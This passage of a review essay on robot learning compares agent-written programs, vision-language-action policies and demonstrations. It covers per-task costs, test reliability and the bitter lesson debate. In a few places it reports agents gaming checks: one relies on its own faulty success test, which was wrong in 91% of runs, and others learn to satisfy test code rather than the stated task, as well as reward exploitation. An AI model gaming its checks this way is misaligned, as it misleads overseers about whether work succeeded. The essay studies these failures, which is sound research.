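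The half about task structure has less support. Frozen programs and a frozen VLA lost about the same amount of performance on LIBERO-PRO. On new tasks, the programs led in a different simulator and the VLA led on LIBERO-PRO, although the programs' scores there varied widely between runs. Programs do well on a changed task mainly when a person or an agent can rewrite and test them. The VLA also recovered after practice on LIBERO-PRO, but it learned from programs that an agent had written for the changed tasks.

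Several missing comparisons would settle more of this question. *SEAR* let the programs practise under a hardware fault but did not let a VLA do so, and it ran no VLA on the real robot. Its LIBERO-PRO average combines changes of wording, objects, layout and goal, so it doesn't show whether programs and VLAs fail on the same kinds of change. Nobody has tested a VLA trained on human demonstrations and a program with the same sensors under the same faults, or given π0.5 the 15 practice states that Kang and colleagues' agent had. Cui and colleagues changed one hardware property at a time, but an old robot may have a loose camera and worn pads together. None of these studies tests a policy trained on preference comparisons.

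### Failures that an engineer can see

An engineer can often find a program's fault by reading the program. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly successful attempts on their real robot and traced 87 to a limit, rule or movement that the coding agent had chosen itself. Fable 5.1, for example, had set a maximum reach of 0.49 m, although the arm could reach 0.56 m with its gripper tilted. That line of code is easy to find and change once somebody suspects it. Sensor records also help. Programs on RoboLab logged how far the gripper had closed, and the logs showed that it had closed on air in 78% of failed episodes and 18% of successful ones.

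An error in the assumed camera position is harder to notice because the program still produces a normal-looking coordinate and no error message. The log of a failed run can look like that of a successful one until someone compares it with the scene. A faulty check can hide failure altogether. One Opus agent wrote its own test for whether an object was in place. The test reported success in 699 runs and was wrong in 91% of them. The agent saved the test's result as a fact and relied on it in later sessions.

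Programs that succeed in practice can also fail when conditions change. On the real robot, six practice runs each ended after ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded in all ten scenes that a human operator set up. During practice, the agents reset the scenes themselves and rarely produced difficult starting positions. In one task, which was to push a T-shaped block onto an outline, 10 of Opus's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10.

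A VLA has no readable code in which to find a fault, so its faults appear only in its behaviour, and only if someone tests the right change. A robot that ignores its instruction still passes every test in which the scene alone reveals the task. Training records can also fail to show a fault. In one *SEAR* session, a program moved the simulated arm through 14.80 radians in total, but replaying the movement labels it had produced for a VLA moved the arm through only 4.37, and the training loss gave no sign of the error.

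## What does each channel cost as tasks multiply?

Each new task for a robot brings its own preparation and its own tests. A simple model gives the cost of n tasks as

C(n) = F + n · (a + m)

where F is the fixed cost of whatever all the tasks share, such as a set of primitives or a pretrained VLA. The other two costs recur with every task: a is the cost of adding it, and m the cost of checking it and keeping it working. The figures below are illustrative, not measured, and count only people's hours.

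| | Programs | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost, F | 300, to calibrate cameras and build primitives | 60, to set up a recording rig and a training pipeline |
| Adding a task, a | 20, to write and debug a program | 40, for 400 recordings at six minutes each |
| Checking and upkeep per task, m | 10 | 10 |
| Total for 5 tasks | 450 | 310 |
| Total for 12 tasks | 660 | 660 |
| Total for 30 tasks | 1,200 | 1,560 |

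Programs take 240 more hours to set up than demonstrations but save 20 hours on each task, so the two break even at 12 tasks. That number is sensitive to the hours each task takes. If a better pretrained model needs 100 recordings per task instead of 400, demonstrations take less time for any number of tasks. If a language model cuts the programming for each task from 20 hours to 2, programs take less total time from the seventh task on.

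The straight lines are a simplification. A constraint such as a minimum distance from people serves every task, so most of its cost belongs in F. Upkeep also depends on what goes wrong. If a camera moves, correcting its stored position once repairs every program that uses it, whereas a VLA that fails with the new view may need new recordings for many tasks. Preference comparisons take little of a person's time, but the agent has to practise a great deal between them. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 700 answers take under an hour.

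### The shortage of robot data

The 60 hours in the example exclude pretraining, which somebody else is assumed to have done. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) estimates how far robot data falls short of what that pretraining needs. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings at the time, made by people steering robots by remote control, held about one year of data. At that rate, he calculates, collecting a robot dataset of the same size would take 100,000 years.

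The calculation assumes that collection never speeds up and that robots need as much data as language models do. If the amount collected doubled every year, starting from one year of data, the total would pass 100,000 years in year 17. Pretraining on web data also reduces what a VLA must learn from robot data. Some VLAs are already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which exceeds Goldberg's one year, since 20,000 hours is 2.3 years of continuous recording. That is still a tiny fraction of 100,000 years. In Goldberg and Euchner (2026), *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, Goldberg describes the shortage as especially severe for manipulation.

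Goldberg writes that simulated data works well for training robots to walk and fly, but small errors in modeling friction and contact make it unreliable for handling objects. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet recover precise hand and object movements from it. He therefore recommends combining conventional engineering with learning so that robots can do paid work and collect data as they do it. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages, or about seven seconds of data per package. In the cost model, the engineering adds to F and the data comes as a by-product, although data from a sorting machine mostly covers sorting.

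*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate on the claim in its title, which MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises. Daniela Rus argued for data, saying that physics-based models cannot capture tasks such as folding laundry. Aude Billard replied that real-world data is scarce and tasks vary without limit, and Frank Park replied that physical models can guide which data to collect. Russ Tedrake observed that as his team's demonstrations covered more tasks, robots began to recover from errors in ways that engineers used to program by hand. If that holds generally, adding a task takes less work as tasks accumulate.

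Cheaper hardware has lowered the cost of each recording. According to the blog post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a complete four-arm mobile ALOHA kit for teleoperation costs a little over $30,000, about the price of one conventional research arm. The post predicts that data collection by humans will eventually reach its limits and that robots will gather more of their own data.

Programs can also produce demonstrations. In PyRUA-DataFarm, which Li and colleagues discuss, a coding agent rebuilds a task in simulation from one real episode and writes a program that performs it, and a video model makes the recordings look real. Adapting a task costs $21 in model fees on average and each further episode costs $0.80, so 100 episodes cost about $100. Paying a person $20 an hour to record 100 episodes at three minutes each would cost the same. The stronger reason to use the generated recordings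 is that they trained better policies. On five real two-armed tasks, policies trained on them succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on as many teleoperated episodes. Under coloured light and with an unfamiliar tablecloth, the figures fell to 87 and 46.

### Cheaper rewards and primitives

Language models reduced the work of writing rewards by hand first. Eureka, a 2024 system that Li and colleagues describe, has a language model write 16 reward functions at a time and trains a policy with each. It then gives the model statistics on every reward term for the next round. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. Eureka still needs a measure of task success to choose among the candidates, and *MimicAgent* (2026) notes that the search depends on how accurately this measure captures the wanted behaviour.

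DrEureka applied the method to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. A reward that Eureka had found using only simulation produced a policy that did not move the real robot forward. DrEureka added a safety instruction to the prompt, because a policy can raise its simulated score by overworking the motors. It also had the language model choose how widely to vary friction and other physical properties during training. The best policy walked at 1.83 m/s, compared with 1.32 m/s for the human-designed version.

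Language models can also supply the feedback. In *MAPL* (2026), people state goals for a walking robot in plain language, and a language model ranks pairs of behaviours to train a reward model. The resulting policies matched or beat those trained on expert rewards on flat ground, rough terrain, stairs and obstacles.

In such searches, writing the code now takes fewer resources than training policies to test it. A standard search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trains 40 policies. In one of its runs, on a button-pressing task, all eight rewards in the first round passed the code checks, but only training revealed that the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89% success. A full run of Eurekaverse, which writes practice terrain for walking robots, costs about $15 in model fees and takes 192 GPU-hours.

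The fixed engineering work behind primitives has fallen too. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 documentation, a few basic tools and access to ROS 2, the standard software for connecting a robot's sensors and motors. Without custom primitives or earlier practice, the model succeeded in 99.0% of trials on the seven simulated tasks from CaP-X and 39.4% on a harder set of 50 kitchen tasks. Engineers spent many years building ROS 2, but each new team no longer has to repeat most of that work.

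### Hours on real arms

On real robots, the time needed to add a task still varies widely. In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), coding agents developed programs for eight tasks on a pair of robot arms. The agents received camera images and low-level commands but no calibration or ready-made controllers. They took about 1.5 hours to put blocks in a bowl for the first time and 45 hours to push a T-shaped block into place. After ten days, they still had no program that could plug in an Ethernet cable unaided. All four scripted attempts failed, while a version that consulted GPT-6 Astra between movements succeeded in 10 of 17 attempts.

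Skills from earlier tasks helped agents with some new ones. On eight further tasks, agents with a library of these skills wrote programs that averaged 40.0% success, compared with 21.3% without it, and success rose on five of the eight. Finished programs also save time on each run. On tic-tac-toe and block stacking, an agent that wrote its code during the task took almost five times as long as a finished program, mostly because the robot had to wait for the agent's output.

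The ACE-CaP team limited people's involvement to at most ten scene resets per task, not counting resets for demonstrations. The team first compared several kinds of help on one task, plugging in a charger, as *ACE-CaP-0* reports:

| Help for the coding agent | Success in 30 trials | Development hours | Output tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice on request | 60% | 5.9 | 0.86 |
| Advice and videos of human hands on request | 73% | 3.8 | 0.75 |
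| Advice and robot demonstrations on request | 87% | 3.7 | 0.73 |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 53% | 7.2 | 1.16 |
| Advice, robot demonstrations and simulation on request | 100% | 2.6 | 1.09 |
| Robot demonstrations at the start, then practice only in simulation | 0% | 3.5 | 1.86 |

The agent reads arm positions and the order of actions from these demonstrations and writes both into the program, rather than training a policy on them. A handful of recordings can therefore replace hours of trial and error. The program from the last row could not even grasp the plug, probably because the simulated depth camera lacked the real one's blind spots. Each row comes from a single development run, so another run might change their order. The hours also leave out the human effort of giving demonstrations, which the method depends on.

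The agent, which could request help and simulation, then developed programs for eight tasks, including uncapping a bottle and packing shoes. Once frozen, the programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials. This is stronger evidence of reliability than PyRUA-REAL's average of 91.1%, which pools attempts made while the agents were still revising their programs.

### Checking becomes the larger cost

The charger program succeeded in all 30 of its trials, but a program that fails 9.5% of the time would still succeed in all 30 about once in every 20 such tests. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 successes in a row. At 1.65 minutes per trial, that is over eight hours of robot motion, not counting time to reset the scene, compared with 2.6 hours to develop the program.

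The number of these tests can grow faster than the number of tasks. Retraining one network to add a task may change its behaviour on earlier tasks, so a careful team repeats the old tests. If it adds 12 tasks one at a time, it runs 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 sets of tests. Twelve separate programs need only 12 sets, unless a shared primitive changes.

Someone or something also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model reached 0.77. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully inserted. Models trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general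 models they started from.

Errors of this size do the most harm early in a search, when successes are rare. Suppose a judge correctly labels 77% of successes and 77% of failures. If a program works 90% of the time, the judge accepts about 69 successes and 2 failures in 100 attempts. If an early version works 10% of the time, the judge accepts about 8 successes and 21 failures, so nearly three quarters of the accepted attempts are wrong. The tested models also tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, which makes false acceptances more common.

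Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, which were not among the 13, may judge better. Li and colleagues also cite a system whose judgments matched the true outcome at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints. But a policy can learn to exploit the errors of even a fairly accurate judge. In another study they cite, optimising a policy against a learned reward model raised the rate of failures in which the robot handled the wrong object by 10.9 percentage points.

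*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that the easier a verdict is to get, the less one can generally learn about the task from a high score. People judge the intended outcome most directly, but they are slow. An extra check can also delay the next experiment. When Wang, Bi and colleagues had a second agent review each program before it ran, the median wait between trials was 16.9 minutes, compared with 3.4 without the reviewer.

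Written tests are easy to repeat, but they can fail to match the task. Chu and colleagues analysed 413 failures of their Opus 5 agent in simulation. In 79, the test required something the instruction did not mention, and in 19 it contradicted the instruction. Together, these make up 24% of the failures. In 14 episodes the agent opened a drawer by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the test required more than 140 mm. Such mismatches accounted for 59 of the 104 failures on LIBERO-PRO and 38 of the 302 on the kitchen tasks, so the overall share depends heavily on the benchmark.

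A robot can also pass a test with behaviour that nobody wants, like the nine high-scoring but unnatural walking and crawling policies in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. In that study, the correlation between human ratings of task completion and the benchmark score was 0.78 on simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 on assistive care and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. The latter two figures partly reflect the limits of the human raters, since force and speed matter in those tasks and are hard to judge from video. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) also describes a four-legged robot that met every speed command but looked unnatural when moving at low speeds.

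### What is left for people to supply

When a language model writes the program, the reward and the test, all three can contain the same misunderstanding. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the roles to different agents. In PyRUA-DataFarm, one agent writes the test for success, the system freezes it before another agent writes the program, and an independent reviewer examines every recording. These safeguards don't help if the instruction left something out.

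People still have to state the goal and the conditions under which the robot should achieve it. Wang, Bi and colleagues first told their agents to do well on hidden test cases, then gave them the exact limits of the workspace and the range of object positions. After further practice, success on one group of simulated tasks rose from 14.4% to 51.0%, though an unknown part of that gain came from the extra practice. People also suggested a vision model that one agent had overlooked and helped another get past a false contact signal that it kept working around.

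Someone must also decide what counts as success. In one experiment Li and colleagues describe, agents built skill libraries for 16 tasks whose tests disagreed with their instructions. Agents that could read the test code scored 51.6% on those tests, while agents that learned only whether each attempt had passed scored 27.8%. When the researchers rewrote the tests to follow the instructions, the same attempts scored 45.0% and 47.2%, respectively. The agents that could read the code had learned to satisfy the original tests, but they did no better on the tasks as people had described them.

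The way a robot does a task is harder to specify, partly because people disagree about it. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). People can disagree even about a simple verdict. When three people checked the same 30 simulated tasks written by a language model, one accepted 80%, another 63% and the third 41%.

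## Does the bitter lesson count against hand-engineered structure?

Language models now write many of the rewards, primitives and programs that people used to write by hand. This fits a pattern that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation, namely search and learning, have far outperformed methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject.

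Rich Sutton's examples in "The Bitter Lesson" come from four fields. In 1997 a chess program based on deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models that did more computation beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

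Sutton attributes the pattern to the short length of research projects. The available computation hardly changes over a few years, so building in knowledge is the obvious way to improve a system, and it always helps at first. Later the system stops improving, and the built-in knowledge can make it harder to use more computation. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and a general method overtakes the system.

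He gives no formula, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a hand-built system scores 40 points and gains 2 with every doubling of computation, while a general one scores 10 and gains 5. After n doublings their scores are

40 + 2n and 10 + 5n

and they draw level at n = 10. If computation doubles every two years, the hand-built system leads for 20 years. If it doubles every six months, the lead lasts five. In both cases a team with three years to deliver a robot does better with the hand-built system.

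Sutton writes that built-in knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", although time spent on one is time not spent on the other. He also notes that modern vision networks keep some structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image. He does not discuss where a system's goal comes from. In his examples the goal was hardly in doubt, since the rules of chess define winning and a transcript should match what the speaker said.

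### The soft and hard readings

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Anna Rogers distinguishes two readings of the bitter lesson essay. The soft reading is that methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many language researchers believe the hard reading.

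Robot results also count against the bitter lesson. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, when the benchmark's team ran it. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model a different harness and reached 69.9% without any task-specific help. The two evaluations used different episodes, but that probably doesn't explain the 47-point gap. HexaShell's 14 basic tools include one that outlines a named object in the camera image and one that calculates its position and size. Sutton advises against building in simple ways to think about space and objects, but here they helped a great deal, at least in the short term.

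Rogers also points out that Sutton's essay addresses the knowledge that researchers build into a system but leaves out the human knowledge in the training data. A program can generate as many games of Go as it needs, but language models depend on text that people wrote. She quotes Sutton saying in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. A robot program by GPT-6 Astra therefore draws on code and textbooks that people wrote, so its success is not due to computation alone.

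### Where computation has replaced know-how

The soft reading of the bitter lesson fits much of the evidence on robots and games. A heavily shaped driving reward did better than CaRL's simple reward when mini-batches were small, but worse when they were larger. Hand-written bots won the NetHack contest in 2021, which is consistent with Sutton's view that built-in knowledge helps at first.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *ASPIRE*. They kept the robot's functions, the starting positions and the procedure fixed and changed only the language model that wrote and debugged the programs. On ten household tasks with objects in new positions, success ranged from 15% with GPT-6 Luna to 99% with Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Opus 4.6, the model used in the original experiments, reached 56%. On the nut assembly task, the rise from 9% to 100% also came from newer models.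 Better results did not always cost more. Sonnet 5.5 cost $12 per task, while Opus 5 cost $60 and reached only 91%.

Stronger models also used different methods. In one task, the robot has to put a book under a shelf, but the gap is too low for a hand holding the book upright. A human demonstrator tilted the book and slid it in. Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet, stalled, and never succeeded. Opus 5.5 used a method that nobody had written into the robot's functions. It knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under, which worked in 68% of episodes.

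These results show how much a better model can do with human-made structure, but they don't show that the structure is unnecessary. All twelve models called the same functions for perception, grasping and planning. They also had plenty of practice, since ASPIRE, as Huang and colleagues point out, develops a separate program for each task under each kind of change, with 15 starting states for debugging. The models differ in training data and methods as well as computation, so the range from 15% to 99% does not isolate the effect of computation.

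Chu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their agent, which wrote its own tools for processing images, measuring distances and controlling motion. They suggest that such agents don't have to depend on a growing set of human-made abstractions.

In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested what extra know-how adds to an already strong model. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot in 111 RoboDojo episodes covering all 42 tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and include credit for partly finished tasks.

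| Addition to the default system | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0 |
| Pictures from a successful episode of the same task | 39.9 |
| A written record of that episode's movements | 35.2 |
| A skill library that an agent wrote over five rounds | 37.0 |
| Grip readings, estimated depth and permission to run code | 50.3 |

Neither form of demonstration clearly beat the default, nor did the skill library. In a separate comparison, the score was 34.6 with named skills such as "pick" and "handover" and 34.7 without them. The demonstrations did change what the robot did. In a task based on mahjong, one arm must flip a tile and the other must add it to a row. The model copied the handover between the arms from the demonstration, then knocked the row over with the final push and scored zero. A task requires many abilities, so after one is corrected, the robot often fails because of another.

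Better information about the scene helped much more, though the last version also had no limit on its number of decisions. When the model could run code, it used 123 of 132 runs for geometry, such as finding a point in space from two camera views. HexaShell's designers had built similar calculations into their tools, whereas here the model wrote them itself.

The study is less informative about larger amounts of experience, because the skill library came from a single practice run per task. Every version also received a description of the task and of the stages that earn points, so the experiment varied the advice on how to do each task but never removed the statement of the goal.

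### Can computation reveal what people want?

Hand-engineered structure can contain both knowledge of how to do a task, such as where to grip a mug, and a statement of what a person wants, such as which shelf the mug belongs on. The main reply to the bitter lesson is that more computation can supply knowledge of how to do the task but cannot by itself reveal what the person wants.

In Jeon and colleagues' method of inferring rewards from choices, if two candidate rewards explain the evidence equally well, the machine's odds between them stay where they started, however long it calculates. A language model can start with a good guess because its training text describes many animal pens, so it might give odds of 20 to 1 that a person wants a gate. But those odds come from what people have written, and if they are accurate, guessing that a person wants a gate will still be wrong for about one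 person in 21.

HexaShell's optional guidance uses both kinds of content. It consists of about a page of advice per task, which an AI agent drafts from the records of earlier runs and a person reviews. With the guidance, the success rate on RoboDojo rose from 69.9% to 85.0%. Of the 1,020 episodes on tasks that had a page, 234 succeeded only with the guidance and 37 only without it.

| Task | Part of the guidance | Successes without, of 30 | Successes with, of 30 |
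|---|---|---|---|
| Mahjong | Move the tile drawn from the wall, not the one the opponent discarded | 0 | 30 |
| Pack a box | A box that has shifted but is still upright counts | 8 | 26 |
| Plug in a charger | Keep the hand level and let go only when the plug is fully in | 9 | 28 |
| Build a tower | Take one pillar from each side of the table for each level | 14 | 29 |

The first two rows mostly clarify what counts as success, and the last two describe a method. The mahjong result supports the reply most clearly, because the robot could already handle the tiles but moved the wrong one.

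The charger and tower results show that know-how can still help one of the strongest models, which seems to conflict with JustRUA. The quality of the advice may explain the difference. A single demonstration doesn't show which of its details matter, while the charger page records that all 13 attempts to insert a plug tilted by three degrees or more failed. HexaShell's better perception may also have left more failures that advice could fix.

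Sutton could fairly claim this know-how for his side, since a machine discovered it by trial and error. The machine also learned the success conditions by trial and error, but only because the benchmark scored every run. In ten practice runs, the agent moved the opponent's tile, scored zero each time, and learned from those scores. The people who wrote the scoring rule had already stated what they wanted. Without a score or some other sign of approval, more practice would not have revealed which tile to move.

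An earlier version of HexaShell shows that detailed structure can fail even when no person writes it. Over 769 rounds, an agent wrote about 78,000 lines of tools for particular tasks. Once frozen, the tools passed only 36% of the episodes on which the agent had developed them. An audit found that they contained object sizes copied from the practice scenes. The later version, with general tools and about 2,700 lines of guidance, did far better, though Gao and colleagues also changed several other parts of the system.

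### When one rule mixes method and goal

It is often hard to tell which parts of a program state a goal and which are only methods, because a state machine doesn't mark the difference. The pen agent's rule to build the pen before fetching animals is only a method, and a stronger agent could drop it. A rule that a care robot must disinfect its gripper before touching a patient has the same form, but the order is part of what people want.

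A single number can combine what people want with what helps a machine achieve it. SafeHarness keeps the gripper at least 12 cm from an obstacle at the same height. Suppose people want 5 cm of clearance and the other 7 cm allow for measurement errors. Better perception could shrink the allowance to 1 cm, but it could not show whether 5 cm was the right distance. The lane-centre term in CaRL's reward also combines them, since it helps a car learn to drive and reflects the wish that cars keep to their lanes. The reply to Sutton therefore applies to only part of such a rule, and the rule's designer may never have separated the parts.

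Human-written methods can also limit what a model tries. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same expert-written skills for five simulated tasks. After two rounds of feedback, the models' programs succeeded in 44% to 81% of tests, compared with 82% for programs written by people. Four models that wrote 4% to 7% of their code from scratch reached 44% to 48%, while Opus 5 at its highest effort wrote 24% from scratch and reached 74%. Chen and colleagues conclude that expert skills confine weaker models but give stronger ones something to build on. This correlation does not prove that writing new code improves success, since a more capable model may be better at both reusing and writing code.

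Human know-how also kept its lead on only some tasks in this study, which the averages don't show. Every model beat the human-written program at routing a cable, scoring 72% to 83% against the program's 47%. At packing syringes, human-written programs succeeded in 90% of tests and the best model's in 60%.

### Demonstrations and preferences under the same lesson

If the bitter lesson counts against putting human knowledge in code, it also counts against putting it in training data. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but is unlikely to exceed them in important fields. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more through trial and error.

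They also object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened. These can still come from people. For example, someone can report how a cake tasted after eating it, instead of guessing from the recipe.

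By this standard, the bitter lesson counts more against demonstrations than against preference comparisons. A cloned policy gets no signal that another method would work better, and in *SEAR* the trained VLAs rarely beat the programs they had learned from. A person comparing two videos sees some of the consequences, though not the forces.

Silver and Sutton do not remove people from the choice of goal. They propose a learned reward that selects and combines measurements according to what the user asks for, and that changes when the user is dissatisfied. In symbols,

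w* = the w that maximises U(π_w), where π_w maximises r_w

Here w is the set of weights on the measurements, r_w is the resulting reward, π_w is the policy trained on it, and U is how satisfied the user is with that policy. Suppose someone asks to get fitter and the reward counts only steps. If the user reports sore knees, the outer level can shift weight from steps to sleep and heart rate. The inner level can use all the available computation, but U still has to come from a person. This proposal is consistent with the main reply to Sutton's essay, although it conveys the goal through feedback instead of hand-written code.

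Sergey Levine of the robotics company Physical Intelligence applies a similar argument to substitutes for real robot data, such as simulations, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers. People have to design how each substitute corresponds to the robot. More capable models are better at telling substitute data from real data, so less of what they learn from the substitute carries over to the robot. Hiding the differences from the model also hides information it could use. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement real data but not replace it.

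The evidence for Levine's argument is mixed. Simulation has worked well for walking, and policies trained on PyRUA-DataFarm's generated recordings did better than policies trained on teleoperated ones. The argument is more convincing for tasks that depend on friction and touch. If a policy trained only on substitutes kept improving on those tasks as its network grew, that would be evidence against Levine.

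Levine's own plan for getting real data leaves room for engineering. He told Dwarkesh Patel that once robots are useful enough to deploy, they can collect experience and improve from it, and that a narrower job gets them deployed sooner. Hand-engineered structure could then help produce the experience that later replaces it, as in Goldberg's proposal for closing the data gap.

### What the critics say

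The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that people designed convolution so that a network would not have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Learning this from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also design the network, the training procedure and the labelled data. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human ingenuity, because the human work has only moved to these tasks. He wants researchers to compare everything each solution requires, including electricity. He wrote that a self-driving car's computers then used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

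Moving the work can still save a lot of it. HexaShell's designers wrote their vision and motion tools once for every task, while the earlier version needed new tools for each one. By Brooks's own measure of total cost, general tools are better if enough tasks share them. His point about computation is harder to dismiss. He warned that some computer architects expected the doubling time for a single chip to grow from one year to twenty. At that rate, the ten doublings in the invented example above would take 200 years unless developers bought more chips, which only large companies can afford.

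Brooks made a more specific prediction in 2025. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that current humanoid robots will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions, perhaps billions, of dollars being spent on training them. Scientific American quotes his forecast that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. A few months earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had said that a solution was a few years away.

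Results since then show progress but don't settle the disagreement. In the ASPIRE study, GPT-6 Astra solved a Rubik's Cube with a pair of real robot arms. Its first attempt failed after 51 minutes, and the next two succeeded in 39 and 77 minutes. The time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to three as the agent wrote down what it had learned. This is impressive for a model without training on the task, but it is slow, and the robot was not a humanoid. Brooks would be proved wrong if a humanoid did even simple handwork profitably before late 2035.

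In the 2025 debate on whether data will solve robotics, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT argued that without models "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't", as MIT CSAIL reports. Her concern is understanding and safety, which Sutton's essay leaves out and an average success rate does not measure. A network can beat a hand-written controller on average without anything like the proof that a barrier function provides, although that proof depends on its assumptions.

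Daniela Rus, who argued for data, leads a team that records people's movements, gaze and fingertip pressure as they cook, so that robots can learn how to recover when an ingredient slips. Her team's work supports the case for data but not quite the bitter lesson, because the recordings capture human skill. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured a hybrid approach. Russ Tedrake, who had also argued for data, said afterwards that robotics will "probably need both data and models".

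### What result would count against each side?

According to the bitter lesson, know-how should become less useful as models improve. Researchers could test this by running ASPIRE's twelve models with and without HexaShell's pages, after removing everything in the pages about what counts as success. If the remaining advice helped strong models at least as much as weak ones, that would count against Sutton's view, whereas no benefit to the strongest models would count against the view that hand-written methods will stay useful.

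The test would have to account for scores near 100%. HexaShell's full guidance cut failures by about half, from 30.1% to 15.0%. If a later model failed 4% of the time without guidance and 2% with it, the gain would fall from about 15 percentage points to 2, but the guidance would still prevent half the failures. Tasks that the best models often fail would give a clearer answer. The models would also need the same number of scored attempts, since an agent with enough of them can write the guidance for itself.

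The claim that computation cannot reveal a goal needs a different test. Suppose half of a robot's users want their towels folded in thirds and half in quarters, and nothing about a user indicates which. A robot that gets no instruction, score or correction should fold the towels the way its user wants half the time. If more computation alone raised that rate, the claim would be false.

A more realistic threat is that the claim is true but matters little. Language models can already predict what most people want in most kitchens, and a one-sentence instruction may settle much of the rest. If users were as satisfied with robots given one sentence as with robots given a full specification, there would be little reason to write goals into structure. Current results suggest otherwise. On some tasks, Kang and colleagues' agent could handle the objects but lacked information about what to build,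 and mismatches between instruction and test accounted for about a quarter of the failures that Chu and colleagues analysed.
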